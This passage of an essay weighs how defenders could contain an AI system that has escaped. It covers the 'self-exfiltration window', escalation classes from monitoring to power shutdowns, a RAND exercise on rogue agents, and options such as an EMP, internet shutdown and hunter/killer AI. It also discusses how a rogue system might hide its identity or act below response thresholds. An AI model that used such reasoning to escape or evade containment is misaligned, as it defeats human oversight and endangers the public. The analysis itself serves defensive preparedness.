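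The amount of compute a serious attack requires is therefore crucial. If a system has 100 GPUs and needs 800, getting there takes 13 years at 1.3% growth a month and more than two years at 8%. Defenders who lose nine days to paperwork would still have plenty of time, as long as they were looking for the system. If 100 GPUs are enough, slow growth gives defenders no protection.

### How much time defenders have

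Defenders have their best chance just after an escape, when a capable system has become independent but still relies on a few identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". It could be short, since Air and colleagues' model spread through three more machines in under three hours, though these were easy targets.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

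| Class | Response to a hostile AI system | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against it | At most one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying it compute, coordinating with other countries | Important infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, probably for billions of people |

Each step up the ladder needs approval from a higher level of government, so approval may take longest when delay is most dangerous. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when stock markets fall, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. A hostile system adapts to the response, so against it the framework favors deliberate steps that stay in force until defenders confirm that the threat is gone, and allows automatic measures only in extreme circumstances.

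The framework also suggests using a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. This is a sensible way to protect bystanders, but a rogue system could still do a great deal of harm below the threshold. Backup supplies of food, power and medicine would lower the threshold by making shutdowns less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that they would also make officials more willing to act and could deter a system planning a takeover. Deterrence is the weaker of these benefits, because a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take the risk anyway.

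Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

Defenders can also lose time working out who is attacking. In RAND's exercise, which it ran four times in 2025, participants first heard that hijacked vehicles, drones and other machines had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible. The responses they preferred for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for Chinese moves against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A rogue system's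 effort to hide its identity can therefore also delay its opponents.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But participants thought the government had little ability to shut down dangerous machines selectively, and they wanted rules of engagement for autonomous AI systems. The week's delay was scripted, so the exercise is better evidence of missing plans than of how long a real investigation would take.

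### What late action costs

Vermeer's study of three extreme responses shows how bad the options become once a rogue system has spread around the world.

An electromagnetic pulse would require exploding nuclear weapons in or near space. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

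An internet shutdown would be less destructive but hard to carry out. Defenders could disable the 13 root servers, most of them run by American organisations, behind the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical network would mean disabling more than 600 undersea cables, over 1,000 exchange points and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and defenders would then have to remove it without the internet.

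Vermeer considers using specialised AI against a rogue system relatively promising, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system's copies and delete them.

The makers of a hunter/killer AI would have to restrict it to keep it under control, while the rogue system it pursued would be free of such limits. But the hunter could use entire data centres, and the rogue system would have to scrounge for machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions, assuming that an AI's abilities depend on its compute. Gruetzemacher is less hopeful and expects that an effective hunter would need to be as unconstrained as its target, though nobody has tested either view.

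If Gruetzemacher is right, defenders can win this contest only by accepting the danger they are trying to remove. They could still use the hunter's extra compute more safely, such as to find flaws and check suspicious accounts, but these uses work best before the rogue system has spread.

### The best case for each side

The argument that a rogue system's costs match or exceed the defenders' handicaps rests mainly on evidence about human outlaws and computing power. Illegal firms usually stay small, large purchases need partners who can cheat them or inform on them, and hundreds of hidden GPUs are a tiny fraction of one leading supercomputer. Defenders also gain over time, because their models improve and they can approve plans in advance. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts shows that some delays depend on policy. The argument's weakest assumptions are that a rogue system needs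 to grow and that it will pay for its machines as a human business would.

The opposing case relies on the incidents of 2026 and on studies of emergency response. In the incidents, agents broke into a company within days, staff missed warnings for weeks, and commercial models refused to help the victim. Governments lack agreed thresholds, and their strongest measures could do catastrophic harm. This evidence comes from AI systems themselves, which is a great advantage over figures about cocaine dealers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to pay for compute or survive a search. RAND's exercise and Vermeer's study both begin with a system that has already spread widely, so they leave out the period in which hiding, illegality and scarce resources would hinder a rogue system most.
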